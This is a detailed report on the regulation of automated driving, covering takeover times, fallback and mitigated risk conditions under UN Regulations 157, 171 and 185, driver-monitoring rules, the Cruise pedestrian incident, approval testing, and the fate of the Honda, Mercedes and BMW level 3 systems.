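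Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, gave 32 people in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning to take over. Drivers given less time decided sooner but generally drove worse. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than 1.2 kilometres in 35 seconds.

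A quick takeover is not necessarily a good one. In the British Department for Transport's study *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge*, people who had been using a mobile phone took back control more quickly than others but may not have fully understood what they had to do, as IOTA reported. Many kept using the phone as they started to drive.

That result is surprising because *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019), which combined 129 studies, found that drivers with a handheld device took longer to take over. The British participants may have been quick because they didn't put the phone down first. Regulation No. 157 can require the car to switch off its own screens, but not the driver's phone. The open questions listed by researchers at the University of Warwick include which activities are appropriate during level 3 driving and how they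 affect the handover.

Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers respond faster to warnings with sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, which supports the rules on signals. Similarly, the requirements for a transition demand in the joint report on automated vehicles by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission include a clear, multi-sensory signal and sufficient time to gain situational awareness. "Sufficient time" describes the aim better than "10 seconds" does, but it doesn't give test engineers a fixed duration to measure.

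### The insurers' objection

In October 2020 Thatcham Research, the British insurers' vehicle research centre, and the Association of British Insurers urged ministers to rethink plans to allow these systems on British roads. They said the systems couldn't do what a competent and engaged driver can and weren't safe enough to count as automated driving (Ames, 2020, *Thatcham and ABI give ALKS the red X*). By Thatcham's count, the proposed systems met only two of the twelve principles for safe automated driving that the two bodies had published in 2019.

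According to AutoDaily, Thatcham said that current systems could interpret the road only up to about 120 metres ahead, which leaves about four seconds at 70 mph, but that drivers need more than 15 seconds to engage properly and react to a hazard. Auto Express' *Proposed hands-free driving laws "will put lives at risk", warn safety experts* gave Thatcham's figure as 10 to 15 seconds, in which a car could travel almost 500 metres.

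The regulation requires the system to keep driving after it issues the demand, and to be able to stop for a stationary obstacle at any speed at which it operates. The comparison between four seconds and 15 is therefore less damning than it would be if the system stopped driving when it issued the demand. The 70 mph calculation also used a speed above the UN rule's limit at the time, which was 60 km/h. At 60 km/h the car takes about seven seconds to cover 120 metres, and it can stop in 35 metres at the MRM's braking rate.

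At 130 km/h, an unresponsive driver has at least 19 seconds before an ordinary MRM stops the car, and can still take over while it is braking. This answers the claim that 10 seconds is too short for drivers who are slow to respond, but the experiments on drivers who take over too soon raise a different problem, which a longer wait would not solve. The system protects those drivers by checking that they are attentive before it hands back control, and the reliability of that check depends on the accuracy of its sensors.

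The insurers also objected to stopping in a live lane. Their four "non-negotiable" criteria included that the car must be able to find a "safe harbour" at the side of the road and to change lanes to avoid an incident, according to Wheels Within Wales' *Government misguided by science of assisted driving*. The insurers were right here, and the carmakers had made much the same request about lane changes during an MRM eight months earlier.

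The 01 series resolved most of this objection for systems that drive faster than 60 km/h, although a car still can't pull onto a hard shoulder where the road has none. Slower systems are still allowed to stop in lane. That is tolerable in a traffic jam, where everyone is moving slowly, but the jam can clear while the car is stopped with its hazard lights on and an unconscious driver inside.

### Fallback when there may be no driver

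The 2026 rules on automated driving systems (ADS) cover two types of feature. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a supplier's explanation, ADSF-1 features rely on a fallback user who must take over on request, and ADSF-2 features don't. With either type, the car may have to reach a "mitigated risk condition", which replaces the MRM of Regulation No. 157.

Experts have been changing this vocabulary for years. SAE defines a "minimal risk condition" as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A commentary published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), an entry in a British glossary, defined it in January 2020 as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised, and by June as a stable, stopped condition. Whether a car meets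 the January definition depends on where it is, but a car stopped in the middle of a junction could meet the June one.

The UN group that drafted general requirements for automated vehicles preferred "minimal" to "minimum" because the manoeuvre has to respond to road conditions and the best available solution, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020). "Mitigated" is a weaker term still, because a risk can be lower than before and still be high. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), citing Stolte and colleagues, makes the related point about the older term that a stopped car, whatever its condition is called, is not in a safe state if its remaining risk exceeds the accepted threshold.

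The old term, "minimal risk manoeuvre" (MRM), remained in parts of the drafts until shortly before the vote. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters replaced it in May 2026 with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in two rows of a table in the new UN Regulation, No. 185. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that they made the same change in the global version and removed the brackets around a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s² in that table. Regulation No. 157 uses the same figure for the MRM. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) also lists changes to the fallback requirements among the last amendments.

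The change shifts the focus from an action to a result, which the rules define only loosely. According to draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements determine when the car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. Under the guidance, the car is expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and possibly the hazard lights. Examples range from stopping in lane to leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking space.

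This flexibility makes sense for rules that cover both a motorway truck and a city shuttle, but it also makes a bad stop hard to penalise. In April 2026 SAE International commented on the list of events that manufacturers must report, which includes a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. SAE pointed out that the regulation doesn't require a report if the car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, because it doesn't define an unsafe stopping place. It also doesn't require a report of conflicts with other road users on the way, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On this reading, a car that stopped on a level crossing would count as having reached the condition.

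SAE was describing the text and didn't suggest that such stops are harmless. In a second comment that day, according to GlobalAutoRegs, it proposed guidance that features with or without a fallback user must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after leaving their operating conditions. Four days later, another paper recommended leaving an explanation of these fallbacks out of the guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group hadn't fully explored how the two types of feature would differ and preferred to wait for the next phase of work rather than speculate.

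The handover to a human also needs more work. UNECE lists amendments submitted in October 2026 by Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation. They would require the system to abandon the handover and fall back to a mitigated risk condition if the user isn't suitably engaged when the available time runs out. If there isn't enough time for a handover, the car would go straight to the fallback. Warnings would escalate if the user didn't re-engage, and activities on the car's own equipment would stop when the handover began.

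Regulation No. 157 has had similar provisions since its early versions, several of them with numbers. The proposals don't include its 10-second figure because the time available depends on the system and the situation. Unlike the older rule, they would have the system reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and allow it to take control back if the car wasn't being driven safely. That would suit drivers like those in the experiments who took the wheel quickly and then steered badly.

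In a December 2025 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed allowing an ADS to fall back to assisted driving. Regulation No. 157 forbids this kind of automatic switch.

If one fault stops hundreds of driverless cars in a fleet at once, they may block a city even if each car has stopped in an acceptable place. The European Commission proposed in October 2026 that manufacturers should have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. The United Kingdom suggested possible rules for a system that doesn't receive the expected remote support. UNECE lists both papers among the candidates for the next phase.

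### A stop that went wrong

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath it, moving about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension order that month. Cruise told the American regulator NHTSA in its recall report that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and so had commanded the car to leave the traffic lane.

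Regulation No. 157 wouldn't have applied on a city street, and it isn't clear from its wording whether the car could have moved after the collision. The braking before the impact would count as an emergency manoeuvre, after which the system continues to operate and may drive off again. A separate paragraph requires the car to respond to a collision as national traffic rules demand, for instance by stopping, and to issue a transition demand. During that demand, a stationary car "may" stay where it is. The regulation firmly bans the car from moving without manual input only after an MRM ends. An authority could find that dragging a pedestrian breached the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk, but it couldn't cite a specific rule.

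The instruction to seek the safest stopping place could even lead to the same mistake. Leaving the lane is usually right, and the Cruise software applied that general principle to a situation it had assessed incorrectly.

The draft global regulation on ADS has a more direct rule. After a collision, the car's duties include "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. This would have prohibited the second movement, whether or not the car identified the type of collision correctly. The mitigated risk condition alone wouldn't have helped, because the car eventually stopped. On SAE's reading, the manufacturer wouldn't have had to report a failure to reach the condition, although it would have had to report the event because of the pedestrian's injuries.

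The Alliance objects that the rule seems to assume a safety agent will be nearby, when emergency services in parts of the United States may take a long time to arrive. A car that has hit a deer on a dark rural road might have to wait in the lane, where the next vehicle could hit it. That danger is real, but a car that can't tell what is underneath it should probably still wait. For the rule to work, someone must be able to release the car once it is safe to move. The British paper on mitigated risk conditions, listed by UNECE, treats the car's obligations after such a stop as an open question. Another British paper notes that the rules don't cover reactivating the system after a fault has cleared.

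## Monitoring the driver

Under Regulation No. 157, drivers may stop watching the road but must be able to take over when the car signals them to. No sensor measures that ability directly, so the drafters chose things that sensors can detect, namely whether the driver is in the seat and has recently shown signs of being awake, and where the driver is looking when taking back control.

### Presence, availability and attentiveness

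The 01 series of Regulation No. 157 has a separate rule for each.

| Concept | What the car checks | When | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened | All the time | The car issues a transition demand |
| Availability | At least two signs have each confirmed within the last 30 s that the driver is available | All the time | The car warns the driver, and after at most 15 s issues a transition demand |
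| Attentiveness | The driver is looking at the road ahead or the mirrors, or the driver's head movement is directed towards the driving task | When the driver takes back control | Holding the wheel isn't enough to end a transition demand |

An unconscious driver would pass the presence check, so the car needs other evidence that the driver could respond.

The regulation's examples of signs that a driver is available are blinking, eye closure, a conscious movement of the head or body, and an input to a control that only the driver uses. The system must treat the driver as unavailable until it detects two such signs. If the car can monitor fewer than two, for example because a sensor has failed or sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, it must start the warning immediately, even if the driver is wide awake. The 30-second limit is far stricter than the intervals of five and fifteen minutes delegates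 were debating in early 2016.

None of these signs requires the driver to look at the road. A driver absorbed in a film still blinks and shifts in the seat, so the system counts them as available. This is deliberate, because a system that required the driver to watch the road would offer little more than driver assistance.

The car does not have to turn off films and games on its own screens until it issues a transition demand or the system switches off. A film may therefore legally keep playing for up to 15 seconds during the availability warning. A manufacturer could pause the film sooner, and probably should, since the interruption would get the attention of anyone watching.

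The attentiveness check protects against a driver who grabs the wheel without looking up. At other times, the steering force and duration needed to override the system must also vary with criteria that include attentiveness, presumably so that a driver who knocks the wheel while reaching for a bag doesn't take control by accident. A driver counts as attentive if they meet any one of the three criteria in the table, or another that is equally safe. The regulation doesn't say how long the driver must look at the road. The manufacturer specifies how the system confirms attentiveness, and the technical service assesses the supporting evidence.

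### How long the car can carry an unconscious driver

Suppose a driver loses consciousness just after the car has confirmed two signs of availability. If the manufacturer uses the full time allowed for each check and then starts the minimum risk manoeuvre (MRM) as early as the rules permit, the car travels this far at a constant speed before it brakes:

| Stage | Time since the driver lost consciousness (s) | Distance at 60 km/h (m) | Distance at 130 km/h (m) |
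|---|---|---|---|
| The signs of availability expire | 30 | 500 | 1,083 |
| The warning ends and the transition demand begins | 45 | 750 | 1,625 |
| The MRM may begin | 55 | 917 | 1,986 |

Braking at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h adds another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the car stops after about 64 seconds and 2.1 kilometres. Even this isn't a legal maximum, because an ordinary MRM has no deadline for starting.

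The delay should be shorter in most cases. The 30 seconds run from the older of the two signs, so if the driver last moved 20 seconds before collapsing, only 10 seconds remain, however recent the last blink. The system may also treat the driver as unavailable at any time, so a camera that recognises a slumped posture could start the warning almost at once. But if the software mistakes the sway of a limp head for a conscious movement, it could keep restarting the 30 seconds.

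For those two kilometres the car is still under the system's control and must still stop for obstacles, so the situation is much less dangerous than it would be in an ordinary car. The main drawback is the delay before anyone can help the driver. Nobody can take over either if the system fails, although the car could begin stopping immediately if the failure were severe. A shorter limit would reduce the delay but set off more warnings for drivers who were merely sitting still.

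### When the driver must supervise throughout

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which are level 2. They aren't designed to handle every situation. The driver has to notice whatever the system misses, so the car must monitor whether the driver is engaged in driving.

The original text, in force since 22 September 2024, distinguishes two kinds of disengagement. Drivers are "motorically" disengaged when they take their hands off the wheel, and visually disengaged when their gaze or head points away from every area relevant to driving at that moment. The manufacturer defines these areas, but the dashboard and instrument panel don't count. Above 10 km/h, the car must react no later than these times:

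| Required response | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel, gaze unknown | Hands off the wheel, eyes on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request to the driver | 5 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| Stronger request with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s | 20 s |
| Alert to take unassisted control immediately | 13 s | Not specified | Not specified |
| Car begins to stop by itself | 18 s | 25 s | 30 s |

If the driver lets go of the wheel and also looks away, the earlier deadlines in the first column apply. A driver who looks away at 130 km/h and never looks back travels at most 650 metres before the car begins to stop, about a third of the distance in the limiting case under Regulation No. 157. The difference is reasonable because nobody is watching for a level 2 system's mistakes when the driver looks away.

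Regulation No. 171 is more lenient than Regulation No. 157 about repeated misuse. It requires the manufacturer to prevent the driver from reactivating the system until the next engine start only if inattention has caused more than one automatic stop. Under Regulation No. 157, a single MRM is enough.

The original version required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but it left numbered placeholders for future rules on hands-free driving and on manoeuvres the system starts itself. According to the European Transport Safety Council's statement *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, newer rules allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel. The council objects that more capable systems turn drivers into passive supervisors, a role to which people are "notoriously ill-suited", while drivers remain legally responsible for everything the car does.

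The regulation's introduction supports part of this objection, warning that the better a system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it. A driver's gaze is probably better evidence of supervision than hands on the wheel, which don't prove attention. But a driver whose hands are already on the wheel can correct a mistake sooner than one driving hands-free.

Work on the regulation continued through 2025. In May, the European Commission reviewed a survey about these systems, and a July paper from the Commission covered a drafting group's discussions of driver monitoring and system-initiated manoeuvres, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171*. Another July paper was about which parts of the draft rules on automated driving systems (ADS) could be used in the auditing rules for assistance systems. In January 2026, GRVA submitted a supplement to Regulation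 No. 171 for the June vote, according to UNECE.

### Do the signs measure readiness?

The introduction to Regulation No. 171 says that driver monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement and can't directly assess "cognitive disengagement". A driver who watches the road while thinking about something else looks attentive on camera. The same weakness affects the check under Regulation No. 157, where it may matter more. A driver who looks up after watching a film for half an hour has to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing, and a glance at the road doesn't show that they have done so.

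TRL's *Technical study for General Safety Regulation, driver assistance monitoring systems DAMS* has a section headed "Available, ready, able and willing driver". These are different conditions. A drunk driver, for example, may be available and willing but unable to drive safely, and could still pass every check in Regulation No. 157 by blinking, moving and looking ahead.

Sleepiness is harder to detect than sleep. Long eye closures are a useful warning, but two signs of availability in 30 seconds show only that the driver was responsive at some point in that time. A driver who keeps nodding off and waking up may give enough signs to count as "available". Regulation No. 171 mentions drowsiness only as an example of what the car might check if the driver has given no input for a long time.

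A European Commission document on distraction reports that drivers who use a phone usually look down, which takes the road out of even their peripheral vision. It also found that distracted drivers commonly glance back and forth between the road and whatever is distracting them. One measure of this is "percentage road centre", the share of a minute in which the driver's gaze falls within 8 degrees of the centre of the road.

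A timer for single glances can miss a driver who repeatedly looks away. Under Regulation No. 171, a driver could look at a phone for 4.8 seconds, look at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat. The first request to look back at the road isn't due until the driver has looked away for 5 seconds, and 0.2 seconds is the shortest glance that may count as looking back. At 130 km/h, the car covers 173 metres during each look at the phone, and the driver's percentage road centre is at most 4%. The regulation requires manufacturers to have a strategy for repeated short glances, such as requiring a longer look at the road, but sets no numerical threshold. A minimum percentage road centre would be easy to add and test, though it would need exceptions for junctions and lane changes, where a careful driver looks to the side.

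False alarms, however, give manufacturers a reason to monitor more than two signs. Suppose a sensor misses each sign in 2% of 30-second periods while the driver is awake, and the misses are independent. A car that monitors two signs and needs both would give a false warning in about 4% of periods, or nearly five times an hour. If it monitors three signs and needs any two, the rate falls to about 0.12%, or roughly once in seven hours.

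The two signs used to monitor a driver may not fail independently. Regulation No. 157 lists blinking and eye closure as separate examples, but one camera usually measures both, and sunglasses can hide both. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US industry group, acknowledges that lighting and eyewear interfere with current monitoring systems. The regulation requires manufacturers to justify their combination of signs with evidence, so a technical service can ask what happens when the camera fails, but it doesn't expressly require the two signs to come from different sensors.

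There is still no agreed technical threshold for readiness. ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) offers a conceptual framework and common terms for level 2 systems, which should make methods easier to compare. It contains no specific technical requirements for monitoring the driver.

### Modelling when to alert the driver

The regulation limits only how long a warning may last before a transition demand, so the manufacturer has to decide when to alert a driver whose attention is starting to fade. Frequent alerts are annoying, but late ones lead to more stops on the motorway. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) treats this trade-off as an optimisation problem for a car under the original lane-keeping rules.

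The proposed system would use eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch that measures heart rate and sweating. A neural network called DeepTake would use these signals and data from the car to predict whether and how quickly the driver would respond to a transition demand, and how well the driver would then drive. The system would class the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. A controller would then choose whether to use each of two alerts and whether to slow the car down.

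In the researchers' example, the controller chooses from eight combinations of alerts and speed in each of 16 situations, so there are 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, possible controllers. A search program looked for those with the best trade-offs between annoyance, risk and progress over a four-hour drive, where improving one of the three would make another worse. It found a close approximation of this set in less than 100 seconds.

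The search was easier than getting the data the model needs on how quickly drivers lose attention and how they respond to each alert. The researchers found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. They described the system as work in progress and had not yet tested it on drivers. A manufacturer can use their method to see how much safety it gives up by choosing fewer alerts, but someone still has to decide how much annoyance is worth a given reduction in risk.

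Calinescu and colleagues report that DeepTake was 96% accurate in predicting whether a driver would respond, 93% for response time and 83% for the quality of the driving afterwards. If one driver in 100 would fail to respond, and the prediction were 96% accurate both for those who would respond and for those who wouldn't, about four out of five alarms would be false. The researchers considered the accuracy sufficient because an automated lane keeping system can always stop the car safely if the prediction is wrong. That argument doesn't work for a level 2 system, which relies on the driver to notice danger.

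### The fallback user in the 2026 rules

The 2026 ADS rules require monitoring only where the system depends on a person. With an ADSF-1 feature, the system must verify that the fallback user is ready before transferring control, according to AUTOCRYPT.

In February 2026, the Alliance told NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, that the draft global regulation required the system to assess continuously whether the fallback user was "awake" and "correctly seated". The Alliance supported the principle but wanted clearer definitions. It understood "awake" to mean not sleeping, and "correctly seated" to mean neither reclined nor too far from the controls. The request is fair, since two manufacturers could disagree about whether a drowsy person is awake. Regulators can be more specific without prescribing a particular sensor, as the two-sign rule in Regulation No. 157 shows.

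Another paragraph concerns where the user is looking. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters considered changing "a driving task relevant area" to "the driving task relevant area" in April 2026, and the change was among the amendments proposed in May for the final draft of Regulation No. 185. Under the old wording, a look at one mirror could arguably have been enough. Guidance accompanying the April proposal defined one area with several zones: the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. The user might need to look at one zone or several, depending on the feature and the traffic.

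Under this guidance, looking at the instruments can count toward the gaze requirement, whereas Regulation No. 171 excludes them. The rules probably differ because the checks have different purposes. Someone about to take over needs to know the car's speed, but a supervisor who stares at the dashboard isn't watching the road. The gaze requirement presumably applies around the handover, since a fallback user who had to watch the road throughout would be doing a level 2 driver's job.

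The proposed wording still leaves the assessor to decide how many zones are enough. A driver joining fast traffic should check the mirrors as well as the windscreen, while a driver on an empty road may only need to look ahead. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* sets explanations and examples beside the regulatory text, so such cases would fit well there.

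An ADSF-2 feature has no fallback user, so nobody has to be awake, sit in a particular position or look at the road for it to work safely. The system therefore doesn't have to measure whether a person is ready to take over, but it also can't rely on one when it can't continue driving. Safety then depends entirely on how well it reaches a mitigated risk condition.

### Privacy objections

A camera that detects whether a driver is awake also collects data on the driver's face and behaviour. The Alliance warned that continuous monitoring could conflict with American privacy law, and cited biometric data statutes in Illinois and Texas. It said more than 20 states have general privacy laws that classify biometric data as sensitive and require explicit consent. The Alliance also thought that constantly tracking a driver's gaze could put customers off, even where monitoring is legal.

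It asked NHTSA to allow other ways of checking readiness that raise fewer privacy concerns. A seat sensor or an occasional press of a button would reveal less about the driver, but also less about whether the driver is ready to take over. The system that Calinescu and colleagues proposed would do the opposite, collecting heart rate and sweating data to make better predictions.

The case for monitoring is strongest when the car uses the images only for the immediate safety check. Regulation No. 157 requires the car to detect whether the driver is available, which it can do without keeping video of the driver's face or sending it to the manufacturer. Biometric laws may still require consent for the check, and a driver who refuses could drive manually. Regulation No. 171 requires manufacturers to explain "privacy management" in the free information they provide about the system, but telling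 drivers how a company handles their data protects them less than limiting what it may collect.

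## Approval: documents, audits and tests

Many of the rules on sensing, stopping and driver monitoring rely on the manufacturer's own declarations, such as a detection range or the signs that a driver is awake. An approval authority then decides whether to accept them. Annexes 4, 5 and 6 of Regulation No. 157 describe how the authority reads the documents, audits the company and tests the car. Mercedes-Benz was the first to complete this process, for the Drive Pilot system in its S-Class. It applied to Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), with the testing company TÜV Rheinland as technical service.

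### The file

The manufacturer submits three copies of a description of the vehicle type and gives the technical service a representative car. Annex 4 divides the supporting documents into three tiers.

| Tier | Contents | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Information document | A brief summary, including the operational design domain (ODD) | It becomes part of the approval |
| Formal package | Functions, components, safety concept and safety management | The authority, for at least 10 years after production of the type ends |
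| Confidential analysis | Hazard analysis, validation plans and results | The manufacturer, for 10 years after production ends, open to inspection |

The annex specifies "brief" documentation, but the formal package has to list every variable the system senses and every output it controls. It also covers automated functions that are present in the car but disabled, the material around each sensor, and how any algorithm that continues to learn processes data.

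Assessors usually have to read the confidential documents at the manufacturer's engineering site. This protects trade secrets, but an assessor who has another question later may have to go back, and an authority in another country has no copy to consult. The technical service must at least record which version of each document it inspected.

### The hazard analysis and the company audit

The manufacturer has to affirm that the system is free from unreasonable risks and support this with an analysis of what could go wrong. The analysis starts with hazards to the whole vehicle and then works through the system both top-down and bottom-up. Working down, engineers might start with the car failing to brake for a stationary truck and look for causes, such as a dirty camera. Working up, they might start with a radar losing power and ask what the car would do.

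The annex suggests established methods of safety analysis, including fault tree analysis (top down) and failure mode and effect analysis (bottom up). It also covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, shadows may interfere with a camera, or a driver may misunderstand a warning or tamper with the system.

The manufacturer must also show that the car will not increase risk compared with "manually driven vehicles", both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. This is a lower standard than competent and careful driving, which the annex uses to define unreasonable risk. An authority could insist on the higher standard, but a manufacturer could cite the comparison with manually driven vehicles.

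The audit of the safety management system examines the company, because a good prototype proves little if the company can't build and maintain the same vehicle for ten years. The manufacturer must show that it has working processes for every stage from design to decommissioning, including monitoring cars in use. Its safety and cybersecurity departments must communicate with each other, its suppliers must meet similar standards, and it must carry out periodic independent internal audits.

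Auditors must be competent in ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO/PAS 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but misjudge a situation. They must also be able to connect these with cybersecurity. Under the annex, they "should" demonstrate this competence through qualifications or training records. The annex doesn't mention statistics or human factors, although auditors have to judge whether the validation covers enough scenarios and whether two blinks show that a driver is available.

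### How deep the checks go

No authority could repeat several years of engineering work, so Annex 4 calls for "spot checks of selected hazards". For each hazard, the assessor checks that the manufacturer's argument is understandable and logical and that the system implements it. A logical argument can still rest on a false assumption, so the authority must also test the car.

One of these tests simulates an internal fault, for example by feeding false signals to a control unit. The authority must run it on at least one unit, but "shall not check" how the system reacts to several simultaneous failures. Read literally, this wording forbids such a check rather than making it optional.

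The number of possible failure combinations is a practical reason to limit testing. *Honda LEGEND の トラフィックジャムパイロット における データ記録（DSSADおよびその他）の概要* (九鬼 [Kuki], 2024), a presentation by a Honda engineer, has a system diagram of the Legend with 14 components, including backups for the power supply and several control functions. That makes 14 possible single failures but 91 possible pairs. A system with one backup for each vital function should survive any single failure, but nobody promises that it will survive losing both a component and its backup. The authority could still sensibly test one or two of the likelier pairs, because under the regulation a sensor failure can become severe in combination with something else.

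The manufacturer may use simulation to support its safety concept, especially for scenarios that are difficult to stage. It must show that the simulation is valid for each scenario and that its results match those of physical tests. The authority may check the simulation against its own track results. Simulation may supplement the physical tests in Annexes 5 and 6 but never replace them.

### Track tests with open parameters

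Annex 5 lists tests that the authority must run or have the technical service witness. The car must stay in its lane while the vehicle ahead swerves, stop for a motorcycle with a car standing behind it, and cope with a vehicle that cuts in while accelerating or braking. In another test, the car approaches a harmless object such as a manhole lid and must not brake harder than 5 m/s², which prevents a manufacturer from passing with a car that brakes hard for everything.

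The manufacturer declares the system's limits, and the authority chooses the test speed, the target and its position, and the curve of the road. The critical scenarios must include some that are difficult and some in which a collision is unavoidable. Where a collision is unavoidable, the manufacturer may show that the system doesn't unreasonably change its strategy, for instance by ceasing to brake because a crash is certain.

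The annex sets no pass criteria of its own; they come only from the regulation's technical requirements, which apply to "any combination of parameters in which the system is designed to work". For example, if the system works up to 95 km/h, the authority can test it with a partly blocked lane on a bend at 73 km/h, and the manufacturer can't object that the test was unannounced.

A fixed test makes cheating much easier. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the laboratory emissions cycle and cleaned their exhaust properly only during the test. Even an honest company tends to focus on passing a test it knows. If a cut-in test instead varies five parameters with ten possible values each, there are 100,000 combinations, and building a car that handles cut-ins is probably easier than preparing for each combination.

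But the authority can run only a few of these combinations. Suppose a system fails in 1% of them and the authority tests 20 at random. The chance that it finds at least one failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the system fails in 5% of them, the chance is 64%. An experienced authority will do better by concentrating on combinations it suspects are difficult, so the method depends heavily on the assessor's skill.

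Tenbrock, König and colleagues (2021), in *The ConScenD Dataset*, pointed out that the regulation gives no parameter values for generating test cases. They extracted more than 340 cut-in and braking scenarios from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and published them for use in simulators. The recordings contain no crashes or crossing pedestrians, and most of the traffic they show is faster than the 60 km/h that the regulation then allowed. An earlier project had published 15 executable scenarios, each with a single set of values.

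Such collections help authorities choose realistic tests, but if every technical service used the same 15, manufacturers would again have a known test to design for. Annex 5 describes its arrangement as temporary, "until such time that specific test provisions have been agreed". More specific provisions would make authorities more consistent, but the drafters should keep the parameters open. They could perhaps agree on how to choose the values without agreeing on the values themselves.

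### Road tests

The car goes onto public roads only after it has passed the track tests and the authority has assessed the risks. Annex 6 lets the authority choose the routes and times. To avoid changing how other drivers behave, they must not know about the test, and the car should look as normal as possible. Engineers may add monitoring equipment but may not modify the systems that drive the car, which makes it harder to present a specially tuned one.

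For a system that works in all traffic, the test normally includes at least 5 hours in heavy congestion and 10 hours in free-flowing traffic. Mandatory scenarios include trucks ahead, merging vehicles and at least ten approaches to stop-and-go traffic. The technical service records speeds, accelerations and distances to other vehicles, and nobody may alter or remove the data.

A test of the minimum length would cover at most about 1,575 km, with five hours in heavy congestion, defined as an average of at most 55 km/h, and the other ten hours at 130 km/h. If a system makes serious errors at random at a rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/n. A 1,575 km test without a serious error therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates higher than about one in 525 km.

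The manufacturer can drive much further. Honda (2021) reported testing the Legend over about 1.3 million km of expressway and simulating about 10 million situations. By the same formula, 1.3 million km without an error would rule out an error rate above about one in 430,000 km, if the software stayed the same throughout. The official drive can reveal an obvious weakness, but evidence about rare errors has to come from the manufacturer.

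A system that passes receives an approval number, and the authority notifies the other countries that apply the regulation. Each car then carries a mark near its data plate, with an E and the approving country's number in a circle (E1 for Germany). Beside the circle are the regulation number and the approval number, which begins with 01 under the current series. The letters LC mean that the system can change lanes.

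### The cars that reached customers

Honda and Mercedes have both claimed a world first, and both claims are defensible. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) approved the Honda Legend on 11 November 2020, after an examination by the laboratory NTSEL, according to the ministry's press release, *世界初！ 自動運転車（レベル３）の型式指定を行いました* (2020). Regulation No. 157 wasn't yet in force, so Japan applied its own standards. Honda (2020) summarised these standards, which have much in common with the UN rule. According to Honda's engineer, the assessment combined vehicle tests, simulation and an audit of development information, and a road test was optional.

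KBA issued the first approval under Regulation No. 157 on 2 December 2021, for the Mercedes system, as Hübner (2021) reported in *World's first approval for automatic lane-keeping system*. The approval covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and Mercedes counted more than 13,100 km of suitable German motorway, according to DW's *Germany green lights Mercedes-Benz's hands-free design* (2021). KBA later extended the approval to 95 km/h based on a report of almost 150 pages, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h* (2024). BMW Group (2023) announced a system for the 7 Series in Germany that worked at up to 60 km/h, including in the dark.

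| System | Approval or launch | Maximum speed | Main conditions | Commercial fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot (Legend) | Japanese approval, November 2020 | About 50 km/h, after starting below about 30 | Congested expressways; no heavy rain, snow or dense fog | 100 cars, for lease only; Honda has discontinued the model |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot (S-Class, later also EQS) | KBA approval, December 2021; extension, December 2024 | 60 km/h, later 95 | At 95 km/h: right-hand lane, a vehicle ahead, above 4°C | Paused; not offered in the revised S-Class |
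| BMW Personal Pilot L3 (7 Series) | German launch, 2024 | 60 km/h | No roadworks, toll plazas, rain or wintry weather | Dropped with the 2026 facelift |

Makers have withdrawn these systems, as reported, but for different reasons. Honda stopped making the Legend because it closed the factory that built it, a closure it had announced in 2017, according to Carscoops (2021). AutoBuzz's *Honda discontinues Odyssey and other niche models in Japan* gave March 2022 as the latest date for the end of production. The Legend's withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about automation.

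BMW confirmed after its annual conference that it was dropping its level 3 system, according to BMWBlog, which listed the option at €5,110. BMW's research chief said in March 2026 that demand wasn't yet high enough to make level 3 profitable, S&P Global (2026) reported. Mercedes has left more room for a return. Its representatives told WardsAuto that the company was now working on a level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, also describes the withdrawal as temporary. S&P Global expected Mercedes to drop the system from the revised EQS too.

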